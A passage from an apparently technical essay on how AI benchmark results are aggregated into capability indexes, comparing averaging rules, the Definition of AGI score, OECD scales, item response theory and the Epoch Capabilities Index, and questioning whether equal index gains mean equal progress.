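A has the higher arithmetic mean when scores are divided by the people's scores, and B has the higher mean when they are divided by the older model's. The order changes because dividing by a low reference score gives a family more weight. The people score lowest on maths, where A is ahead, and the older model scores lowest on visual puzzles, where B is ahead.

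The geometric means change too, but A's is always 0.90 times B's. The geometric mean of a set of quotients equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by that of the denominators. If *G* stands for the geometric mean over the families, the reference therefore cancels:

$$\frac{G(A/R)}{G(B/R)}=\frac{G(A)/G(R)}{G(B)/G(R)}=\frac{G(A)}{G(B)}$$

This makes the geometric mean consistent when the reference changes, but it may not be the right summary. Suppose one machine runs two programs in 1 second and 100 seconds, and another takes 10 seconds for each. Both have a geometric mean of 10 seconds, but the first takes 101 seconds to run both programs and the second takes 20. The geometric mean is also consistent only when scores are divided by a reference, not when a baseline is subtracted from them. In the two-system example, subtracting a baseline of 0.10 from every score changes the ratio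 of the geometric means from 0.90 to 0.82.

For pass rates, the simplest solution is to average the scores without dividing by a reference, since they already have a common unit and the publisher can declare the weights directly.

### How a third system changes the order of two others

A publisher can rank the systems on each task family and average the ranks. Win rate, the share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins, gives the same order if there are no ties and every system attempts every task. Neither measure requires a common scale, but both depend on which other systems are in the comparison.

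A and B each win two families, so they tie on average rank. The following table adds two more invented systems, E and F, which are weaker overall.

| Task family | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Maths | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Office documents | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If only E joins the comparison, it ranks between B and A on office documents and visual puzzles, so A drops to third on both. B then has an average rank of 1.5 and A has 2.0. If F joins instead, it ranks between A and B on coding and maths, so A has 1.5 and B has 2.0. The added system comes last in both cases, with an average rank of 2.5, but whether A or B comes first depends on which system is added.

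Any way of combining rankings that removes this problem creates another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for turning any possible set of rankings into one overall ranking can meet all three of these modest conditions: it follows a unanimous preference, it orders two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, and it does not let a single voter always get their way. Average rank violates the second condition.

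Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt apply this theory to AI in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. A benchmark is diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and stable if irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, don't affect the overall order. They found that more diverse benchmarks tend to be less stable. A battery of four coding tests that all rank the systems alike would put A ahead of B whether or not E or F were included, but it would reveal little more than one coding test. A publisher who wants to rank systems on a varied battery can at least compare every new system with one fixed group of reference systems.

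### *A Definition of AGI*

Some researchers have used such averages to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built mainly by factor analysis of test scores.

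Assessors award points within each domain for narrower abilities. A domain's score stops at 10 points, so encyclopaedic knowledge cannot earn more than a well-educated adult's. The total is therefore an arithmetic mean with an upper limit on each part. The paper's detailed tables give these points:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
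| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The paper gives GPT-5 a total of 58% in its abstract and summary table, but 57% in its discussion. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues also gives 57%. The summary table gives working memory 5 points, although the four parts of that domain add up to 4. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so neither total describes current models.

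Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks in their framework and give examples, but let assessors use the best tests available instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes the score harder to game. They accept that two assessors may reach different totals for the same model. A published score therefore also needs the name of the assessor and the tests used.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, argues that taking the ten domains from an existing theory is an advantage because nobody can quietly narrow them after seeing which ones a system is good at. The paper also notes that the theory did not specify how to adapt the tests to AI or how to weight them, so these choices need to be disclosed.

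The weights matter more for AI models than they usually would for people, because people who do well in one domain tend to do well in the others. GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and none in long-term memory storage. Doubling the weight of that domain to 20%, and reducing the others equally, would lower its total from 57% to 51%. The weights within domains are also uneven, with speech recognition worth 4 points and planning only 1.

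Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still gains 9 points towards general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total could be misleading, since a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* is mistaken in saying that strengths cannot mask severe weaknesses in this score, because it is a simple sum, so high scores in some domains can offset very low scores in others.

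### Lower scores for uneven profiles

Fourati proposes to replace the arithmetic mean with a family of averages called power means, which an exponent *p* makes more or less strict:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1 the power mean is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more influence. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. In the two-system example, the harmonic means are 0.427 for A and 0.571 for B, and B leads for every *p* below about 0.66.

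To avoid choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}M_p\,dp$$

GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24% on the area under the curve (AUC), compared with 27% and 58% on the arithmetic mean. Fourati uses the higher of the two totals for GPT-5. The AUC averages over a chosen range of exponents, and a different range would give a different result.

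The zero for memory storage creates a larger problem. Without an adjustment, GPT-5's power mean would be 0 for every *p* of 0 or below. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a floor of 10⁻⁶, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 10⁻³ would raise the geometric mean to 31% and the area under the curve from 24% to about 29%. The result also depends on the units. The published 16% comes from applying the floor to scores between 0 and 1, but the paper defines scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where the same floor gives 10%. The value of the floor is essentially arbitrary, because no test of memory can distinguish a score of one in a thousand from one in a million.

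With a geometric mean, a small improvement in a weak domain greatly raises the overall score. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. The arithmetic mean would rise three points to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%.

To support the measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the measure's percentage and the ARC-AGI-2 percentage measure different things, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. A harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely they matched.

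A better argument for a severe penalty is that a missing ability can be a bottleneck. If someone needs an assistant to remember instructions for months, extra mathematical skill can't make up for a poor memory. But this justifies the penalty only if the job needs every domain, and translating written contracts, for example, doesn't require a sense of rhythm. A publisher who knows which abilities a job requires can set a minimum score for each and average the other scores, which avoids the arbitrary floor.

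Another penalty, proposed by Chojecki, subtracts a multiple λ of the variance between families from the average. If costs are ignored and the scores are not transformed, B overtakes A in the two-system example once λ exceeds 0.34. A large λ can lower the index when a score improves. With λ = 2, raising A's coding score from 0.90 to 1.00 would lower its index from 0.450 to 0.441, because its scores become more uneven. Chojecki's rule that better performance must not lower the index therefore applies only if the variance does not increase, a restriction that power means do not need.

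*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* uses a weighted geometric mean to combine scores from ten areas, including planning, memory, social coordination and control of a physical body. It first applies minimum–maximum scaling, which gives a system 0 in any area where it does no better than the lower anchor. Without a floor for zeros, a 0 in one area makes the overall score 0, so a software agent that cannot control a robot could score 0 overall, however well it plans.

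### The OECD's separate scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine scales and publishes no total score. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped build the scales, which have five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The experts rely on tests where these exist and use their own judgement elsewhere.

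The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; robotic intelligence |

The average of the nine ratings, 2.4, means very little because the levels are ordered steps, and nothing ensures that moving from 2 to 3 in vision is as large an advance as moving from 2 to 3 in language. The scales also place the same problem at different levels. Language models stop inventing facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, while the critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise these levels.

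An average would also not describe any existing system, because the ratings come from different kinds of AI. The OECD bases the level for creativity on systems such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, and puts typical language models one level lower. The ratings for manipulation come from robotic arms. Together, the ratings show what AI as a whole could do, so they cannot help a buyer choose between two products.

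Separate scales suit the OECD's purpose of helping governments see which kinds of work and education AI could affect. A ministry that plans training for warehouse workers needs the rating for manipulation, and averaging it with a high rating for language would obscure it. But five levels are too coarse to show most year-to-year progress, and the ratings depend heavily on expert opinion. The two chapters also give different standards for reaching a level, with one requiring AI to master all aspects of the level and the other only most of them. Language models reached level 3 for language under the looser standard, despite weak analytical reasoning and invented facts.

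The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This is the strictest way to combine scores, since the lowest one decides the result, and it needs no weights or common unit. But it gives only a yes or no, so a system at level 5 on eight scales and level 2 in manipulation would fail, as would one at level 2 on all nine.

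## Estimating ability from incomplete benchmark results

Every averaging rule described so far needs a score for each system on each benchmark, but in practice most of these scores are missing. Many older models were no longer available when the newest benchmarks appeared, testers seldom run saturated benchmarks on new models, and developers choose which results to publish. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores (19%) for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

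Averaging whatever scores exist can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Epoch AI published an early table of results on three mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from 2024, has only one score in the table, 91% on GSM8K. GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, an average of 56%. The older, weaker model leads by 35 points because its only score is on the easiest benchmark.

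No model in that table has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, but OTIS Mock AIME links the two. GPT-4, for example, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so the competition problems must be much harder. A model that solves 87% of them would presumably get nearly all the GSM8K problems right. This link is weak because only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and none of them solved more than 7% of the competition problems. Their scores show that OTIS Mock AIME is harder, but not precisely how much harder. Other benchmarks in Epoch's collection provide more links.

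### Item response theory

Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers. Item response theory, which Paquin and Jain used in their audit of MMLU, addresses it by estimating ability and difficulty together. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960:

$$P(m \text{ passes } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-d_i)}}$$

Here θ is the ability of test-taker *m* and *d* is the difficulty of question *i*. The chance of passing depends only on the difference between them. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. It is 27% when ability is one unit lower and 12% when it is two units lower. These values lie on an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. A common extension multiplies the difference by a slope, which determines how quickly the chance of passing rises with ability.

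Suppose system G takes an easy and a medium benchmark, and system H takes the medium one and a hard one.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.88 | 0.50 | – | 0.69 |
| H | – | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1 and the medium one has a difficulty of 0. G's score of 50% on the medium benchmark then implies an ability of 0, and H's 73% implies an ability of 1. G scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is two units below G's ability, at −2. H scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so its difficulty is one unit above H's ability, at 2.

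The formula can now estimate the missing scores, giving about 12% for G on the hard benchmark and about 95% for H on the easy one. With these estimates included, G averages 50% over the three benchmarks and H averages 65%, so H leads by 15 points instead of trailing by 19. This comparison relies entirely on the medium benchmark, the only one both systems took, and assumes that all three benchmarks measure the same ability.

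### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory normally uses pass/fail results on single questions. Ho and colleagues apply the curve to a benchmark's average score instead, because question-level results are not available for many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses their formula:

$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \text{logistic}\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

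*C* is the ability of model *m*, which Epoch publishes as the model's index value. *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, defined as the ability at which the expected score is 50%, and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark that mixes easy and very hard tasks has a shallow slope, because each gain in ability lets a model solve only a few more tasks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a version of Chollet's puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

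| Ability on the index | Expected score, WeirdML | Expected score, ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to rise from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Turning the formula round gives the ability that a score *s* implies:

$$C = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 72% on ARC-AGI has log-odds of 0.944. Dividing this by the slope of 0.21 gives 4.5, so the implied ability is 145.4 + 4.5 = 149.9. A score of 59% on WeirdML has log-odds of 0.364, but dividing this by the smaller slope of 0.08 also gives about 4.5. The two scores differ by 13 points, yet both imply an ability of about 150.

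Scores near the middle of the curve are the most informative. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 49% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 index points, while a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to 5.3. A few lucky answers on a saturated benchmark could therefore make a model look much more capable. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. This is true for strong models but not for weak ones.

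### Fitting the curves

The abilities, difficulties and slopes all have to be estimated from the same table of scores. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, that makes 255 unknowns. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which finds the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between actual and expected scores. They added a small penalty for large values to keep the estimates from becoming extreme when there are few data. Even so, they suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because most models score near zero on them and the data cover only the flat end of the curve.

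The analysis left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. If a model had several results on one benchmark under different settings, only the highest was kept. This favours models tested under more settings, since the best of five results tends to be higher than the best of one.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. In the example of G and H, adding 100 to both abilities and all three difficulties does not change any difference between ability and difficulty, so the expected scores stay the same. They also stay the same if the abilities and difficulties are multiplied by 10 and the slopes are divided by 10. Statisticians say that the location and scale are not identified, so the analyst has to fix them by convention.

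Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then has an ability of 1.81, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead assigns fixed values to these two models, its anchors:

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\cdot\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}$$

GPT-4's ability of 1.60 is below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by a quarter of the distance between the anchors, so its index value is 125, close to the 125.7 in Epoch's early table of index values. The match is less close for o3 at its high setting, which gets 146.7 from the same conversion and 144.3 in the table. Epoch calculated the table from a different collection of 1,123 results for 147 models.

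Because the scores of two models are fixed to set the scale, new data about either one can change other models' scores. Suppose new results raise GPT-5's estimated ability by a tenth of its distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but each point now represents a larger difference in ability, and a model that had scored 160 drops to about 157 although its own results are the same. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, and it warns that values may shift slightly for models whose data have not changed.

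### The current Bayesian version

Epoch now estimates the same unknowns with Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior, a description of which values are plausible before seeing any data, and updates it with the scores to get a range of plausible values for each ability. The priors for ability and difficulty are wide and flat. Epoch publishes the average of the range as the index value, with an interval that contains the middle 90% of it. The calculation does not use release date, developer or computing power.

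The new version also treats the scatter of scores around the curve more realistically. Least squares makes no distinction between a ten-point error at an expected score of 50% and one at 98%, although a model that should score 98% cannot score 108%. Epoch uses a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. It moves scores of exactly 0 or 1 to 0.001 or 0.999. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of actual scores around it is

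$$2\,\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%, which Epoch estimates separately for each benchmark. If σ is 0.10, actual scores typically miss the curve by 10 points in the middle and by 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%. On ARC-AGI's curve, these errors correspond to 1.9 and 4.4 index points. A result near 95% therefore counts only about a fifth as much towards the estimate as a result near 50%. Benchmarks with erratic results also count less, because their σ is larger.

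A model gets an index value only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation. Epoch then uses all the model's scores to estimate the value. The *FAQ* gives a looser rule, that any four evaluations are enough. The stricter rule makes sense, because four scores of zero would be compatible with any ability below a certain level. But a model that scores above 90% on almost every benchmark cannot have an index value until it has been tested on enough harder ones.

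Epoch rescales every plausible solution so that the two anchor models stay at 130 and 150. The anchors therefore have no uncertainty intervals, even though their benchmark results are as noisy as other models' results. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors.

Neither version accounts for why a score is missing. Missing scores don't distort the estimate if, among models of equal ability, whether a score is missing is unrelated to how well the model would have done. But if a developer publishes only the benchmarks on which its model did best, the estimated ability will be too high. Epoch acknowledges this risk and tries to reduce it by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of what AI services cost, looked at where 4,605 scores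 in Epoch's database came from. Epoch's own tests produced 23% of them, third-party leaderboards supplied 34%, and developers reported 26%. The rest had no stated source.

### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues checked the fit by comparing each actual score with the score expected from the fitted curve. They report R², which is 1 if the curve reproduces a benchmark's scores perfectly and 0 if it does no better than the benchmark's average score. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Because this comparison uses the same scores used to fit the curve, it does not show how accurately the index would predict unmeasured scores.

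A fairly good fit is unsurprising because AI models' scores share a general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The correlation was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between categories. It attributes part of this agreement to comparing old models with new ones.

The index fits some benchmarks poorly. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its estimated ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding and Google DeepMind more on images.

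Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern in a principal component analysis of nearly the same data. The first component is general capability, and the second, "Claudiness", accounts for the largest share of the remaining variation. According to Ho and colleagues, models with high Claudiness are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

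Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. If a model has an index of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results are typical of a model with a general index of 160, but its other results are weaker. Epoch requires scores on only two benchmarks in a field, so these indexes can rest on very little evidence.

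### Splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

The index treats each benchmark score as one observation, however many questions lie behind it. Suppose that a test-maker divides a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and publishes them as separate benchmarks. A model that scored *s* on the whole scores about *s* on each half. If *f* is the expected score, least squares now has two terms where it had one:

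$$(s_1-f)^2+(s_2-f)^2 \approx 2\,(s-f)^2$$

The same questions therefore count twice as much in the estimate. If three of four equally informative benchmarks imply that a model's ability is 140 and the fourth implies 150, the combined estimate is about 142.5. Counting the fourth as two benchmarks raises the estimate to 144, although the model has answered no new questions.

Ho and colleagues describe this weakness themselves. The Bayesian version probably shares it, because it also uses one observation per benchmark score. Its separate noise estimates could offset the effect only if the half-length benchmarks were much noisier than the original.

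A statistical model of individual questions avoids the problem because it counts each question once, whichever benchmark it belongs to. But a benchmark with 10,000 questions then outweighs one with 100, unless the analyst corrects for size. In both cases, the weights depend on how test-makers grouped their tasks into benchmarks rather than on a declared task distribution, so such an index leaves the first part of its specification undefined. Ho and colleagues suggest choosing the benchmarks deliberately or giving more weight to those relevant to a particular use.

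### Messier's task-level index

In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) built an index from results on individual tasks. They spent about $10,000 testing five models on six benchmarks and combined the results with public ones. The combined data cover 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks and 343 AI models in various harnesses. For each model and benchmark, they kept the harness with the highest success rate. They then fitted Rasch's formula, in which each task has its own difficulty but all tasks share the same slope.

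Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's across the 74 models that appear in both. The correlations were similar for programming (0.85) and mathematics (0.84). If the values are roughly normally distributed, 0.84 means that about one pair of models in six appears in opposite orders in the two rankings. Adding a separate slope for each task hardly changed their ranking; the correlation between the two versions was 0.99.

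This agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because both projects use SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and several other benchmarks. Krsteski and colleagues also caution that abilities are comparable only between models with enough benchmarks in common, and that values for models with few results should not be read as a global ranking.

Excluding tasks that every model fails has a large effect on what the index covers. The index excludes any task whose retained attempts all have the same result, because such a task cannot help to rank the models. The HarveyAI-Lab benchmark has 1,000 legal tasks, which five models attempted once each. Only about nine of the 5,000 attempts (0.17%) passed, so at most about nine of the tasks can remain in the fit, and legal work almost disappears from the index. In contrast, two benchmarks for calling software functions supply 18% of all the tasks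 in the collection.

Krsteski and colleagues also report that a single principal component explains only 25–33.5% of the variation in rankings between benchmarks, which seems to conflict with the strong general factor in other studies. Much of the difference could arise because Krsteski and colleagues replaced each missing result with the benchmark's average. Filling many gaps with the same value weakens the correlations between benchmarks, even if the models' true abilities are closely related.

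### Anchor benchmarks in Zhu's index

Zhu needed an ability scale for 782 models to measure how fast the price of a given level of ability is falling. Zhu's table covers 64 benchmarks and is even sparser than Ho and colleagues', with scores for 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. With so little data, a few results on a new benchmark could distort the scale that connects old models to recent ones.

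Zhu therefore fits the scale in two stages. The first uses only ten anchor benchmarks, which connect models from before and after July 2024. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from each period and a standard deviation of at least 0.10 among the later models' scores, which rules out saturated tests. Zhu sets the scale by giving GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The second stage keeps the anchors' difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates everything else. A new benchmark can then change the estimated abilities of the models tested on it without altering the anchors.

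The formula resembles Epoch's, except that Zhu converts each score to its log-odds, the logarithm used above to calculate ability, and assumes equally large errors everywhere on that scale:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a_k\,(\theta_m - d_k) + \varepsilon$$

A rise from 99% to 99.9% therefore counts as much as a rise from 50% to 91%. Epoch's method gives less weight to results near the top, which suits saturated benchmarks better. Zhu reports that a beta distribution did not work on this table because the fit had no best solution. Estimating a separate error size for each benchmark also failed, because the estimates shrank towards zero on benchmarks with few scores. Epoch's priors limit this problem by pulling each benchmark's error size towards those of the others.

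Any fault in fixed anchors spreads to the whole scale. Developers reported 40% of the scores on Zhu's anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks. Zhu tested whether models of similar ability but different release dates scored differently on the anchors, and found that they did on six of the nine anchors the test could examine. One possible reason is that newer models had seen the test questions during training.

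Zhu repeated the fit without these six. The models kept almost the same ranking (correlation 0.998), but the distances between them changed. When the ability estimates were treated as exact, the estimated annual fall in prices at constant quality shrank from 59% to 32%. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for errors in the abilities, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance. Fixed anchors can therefore give a stable ranking even when the distances between models remain uncertain.

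### Four abilities instead of one

A single ability score works less well when the comparison includes people as well as AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles but little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale of difficulty can fit both groups' results.

A version of the index from August 2026 therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. It includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and treats each group like another model. The expected score is

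$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lambda_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

where *g* is the score from blind guessing and λ is the loading of benchmark *b* on ability *k*. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The developers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (puzzles such as ARC-AGI), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with tools) and legacy question answering, which covers old and largely saturated tests.

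The data are too sparse to determine so many unknowns. Only 6% of the table's cells contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores for estimating four abilities. When the developers ran the fit several times without further assumptions, the runs converged on two different sets of abilities. As in factor analysis, many combinations of abilities and loadings produce nearly the same expected scores.

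The developers then added two assumptions about order. The first is a strict requirement that a domain expert be at least as good as a skilled generalist in all four abilities, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The second is a looser expectation that each new release in a model family will improve on the previous one, by more if more time has passed, but the fit can depart from it if the data don't support it. With only the first assumption, different runs still produced different versions of the four abilities. With both, the runs produced consistent abilities, and this version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a version with a single ability.

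When a recent model has few results, part of its apparent progress comes from the assumption that new releases improve. No frontier model has been tested on the benchmarks that mainly define legacy question answering, so the positions of recent models on that ability come from this assumption.

Even with both assumptions, the ten final runs differ in how humans compare with AI models. In six runs, the best models rank above the average adult in fluid intelligence, and in the other four they rank below. Those four runs also give the human groups much lower agentic capabilities than the other six do, so the best models will soon pass every human group. In the six, the best models have only just reached the level of a skilled generalist in agentic capabilities. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. Few human results exist for long agentic tasks, and collecting more would do the most to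 show which solution is right.

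## Whether equal differences on an index mean equal gains

The best value on Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, while METR's time horizon, which also tracks AI progress, has curved steeply upward. A reader has to know what a step on each scale represents to tell whether AI is improving steadily or ever faster.

Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not increase linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

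In Epoch's statistical model, a ten-point gain multiplies an AI system's odds of success on a given benchmark (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%) by the same factor, whether the system starts at 100 or at 140. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

A larger gain on an index can seem less impressive than a smaller one. When Ho and colleagues added older models to their data, they estimated abilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found it less impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the change less striking, or that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

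### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis (2026) gives a simpler explanation in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis argues that the distances between AI models on an index come from the assumptions of the statistical model, so there was no reason to expect them to match anyone's sense of progress.

Lewis distinguishes two inferences. The first is from a test result to what the test measures, and the second is from there to what people care about. Both hold for sprinting, where someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. The second fails in football, where a stopwatch measures running speed just as well, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at the game.

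A loose connection is enough for a ranking. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but we can't conclude that the first is 50% better. Comparing the sizes of differences requires both steps to be close to exact, and Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability meets this standard.

### How the curve sets the distances

In an index like Epoch's, the link function converts scores into distances. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is a gain of one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% is a gain of two.

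Other curves give other distances. The table recalculates the gains, counting the rise from 27% to 50% as one unit in every row.

| Link function | 27% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Cumulative normal curve | 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Straight line | 1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Slow start, fast finish: 1 − exp(−eˣ) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Fast start, slow finish: exp(−e⁻ˣ) | 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

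The curves agree fairly well in the middle, but the value they give to a rise from 88% to 98% varies by a factor of more than six. The available data do little to settle which curve is right. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and found that they fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. In chess, there were enough data to decide a similar question. Weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted, so rating systems switched to the logistic curve.

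Lewis accepts that the choice of curve mostly affects fine detail. Epoch's index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of the ranks alone would look similar. But ranks measure progress poorly because they depend on how often companies release models. A company that splits one large improvement into 100 small releases raises the top rank by 100 places instead of one.

### What equal slopes secure

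Rasch's model gives every question the same slope. The difference between two systems' log-odds is then the same on every question:

$$\ln\frac{P_A}{1-P_A}-\ln\frac{P_B}{1-P_B}=\theta_A-\theta_B$$

If one system leads another by one unit, its odds of answering a question correctly are 2.72 times the other's, whether the question is easy or hard, because the question's difficulty cancels out of the ratio. Any set of questions that fits the model therefore gives the same comparison between the two systems, apart from chance.

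If the slopes differ, the right-hand side becomes α(θ_A − θ_B), so the size of the lead in log-odds depends on the benchmark. Which of two benchmarks is harder can also depend on the model. In Epoch's fit, WeirdML is easier than ARC-AGI for models below 145.4 and harder for models above it.

A publisher could look for benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis objects that the resulting scale would still measure only the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may not be proportional to the underlying ability. If the publisher chose the benchmarks because they fitted Rasch's model, their good fit would not be independent evidence for the model.

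Rasch's model also leaves open what counts as an equal amount of ability. Replacing each ability and difficulty with its exponential, *S* = e^θ and *Q* = e^d, gives

$$P=\frac{S}{S+Q}$$

This formula predicts exactly the same results, but abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so steady growth on the first scale is exponential growth on the second. This version is the Bradley–Terry model, from which Elo ratings derive. It has a true zero, at which a player always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. Test results cannot show which of the two scales gives the real amount of ability.

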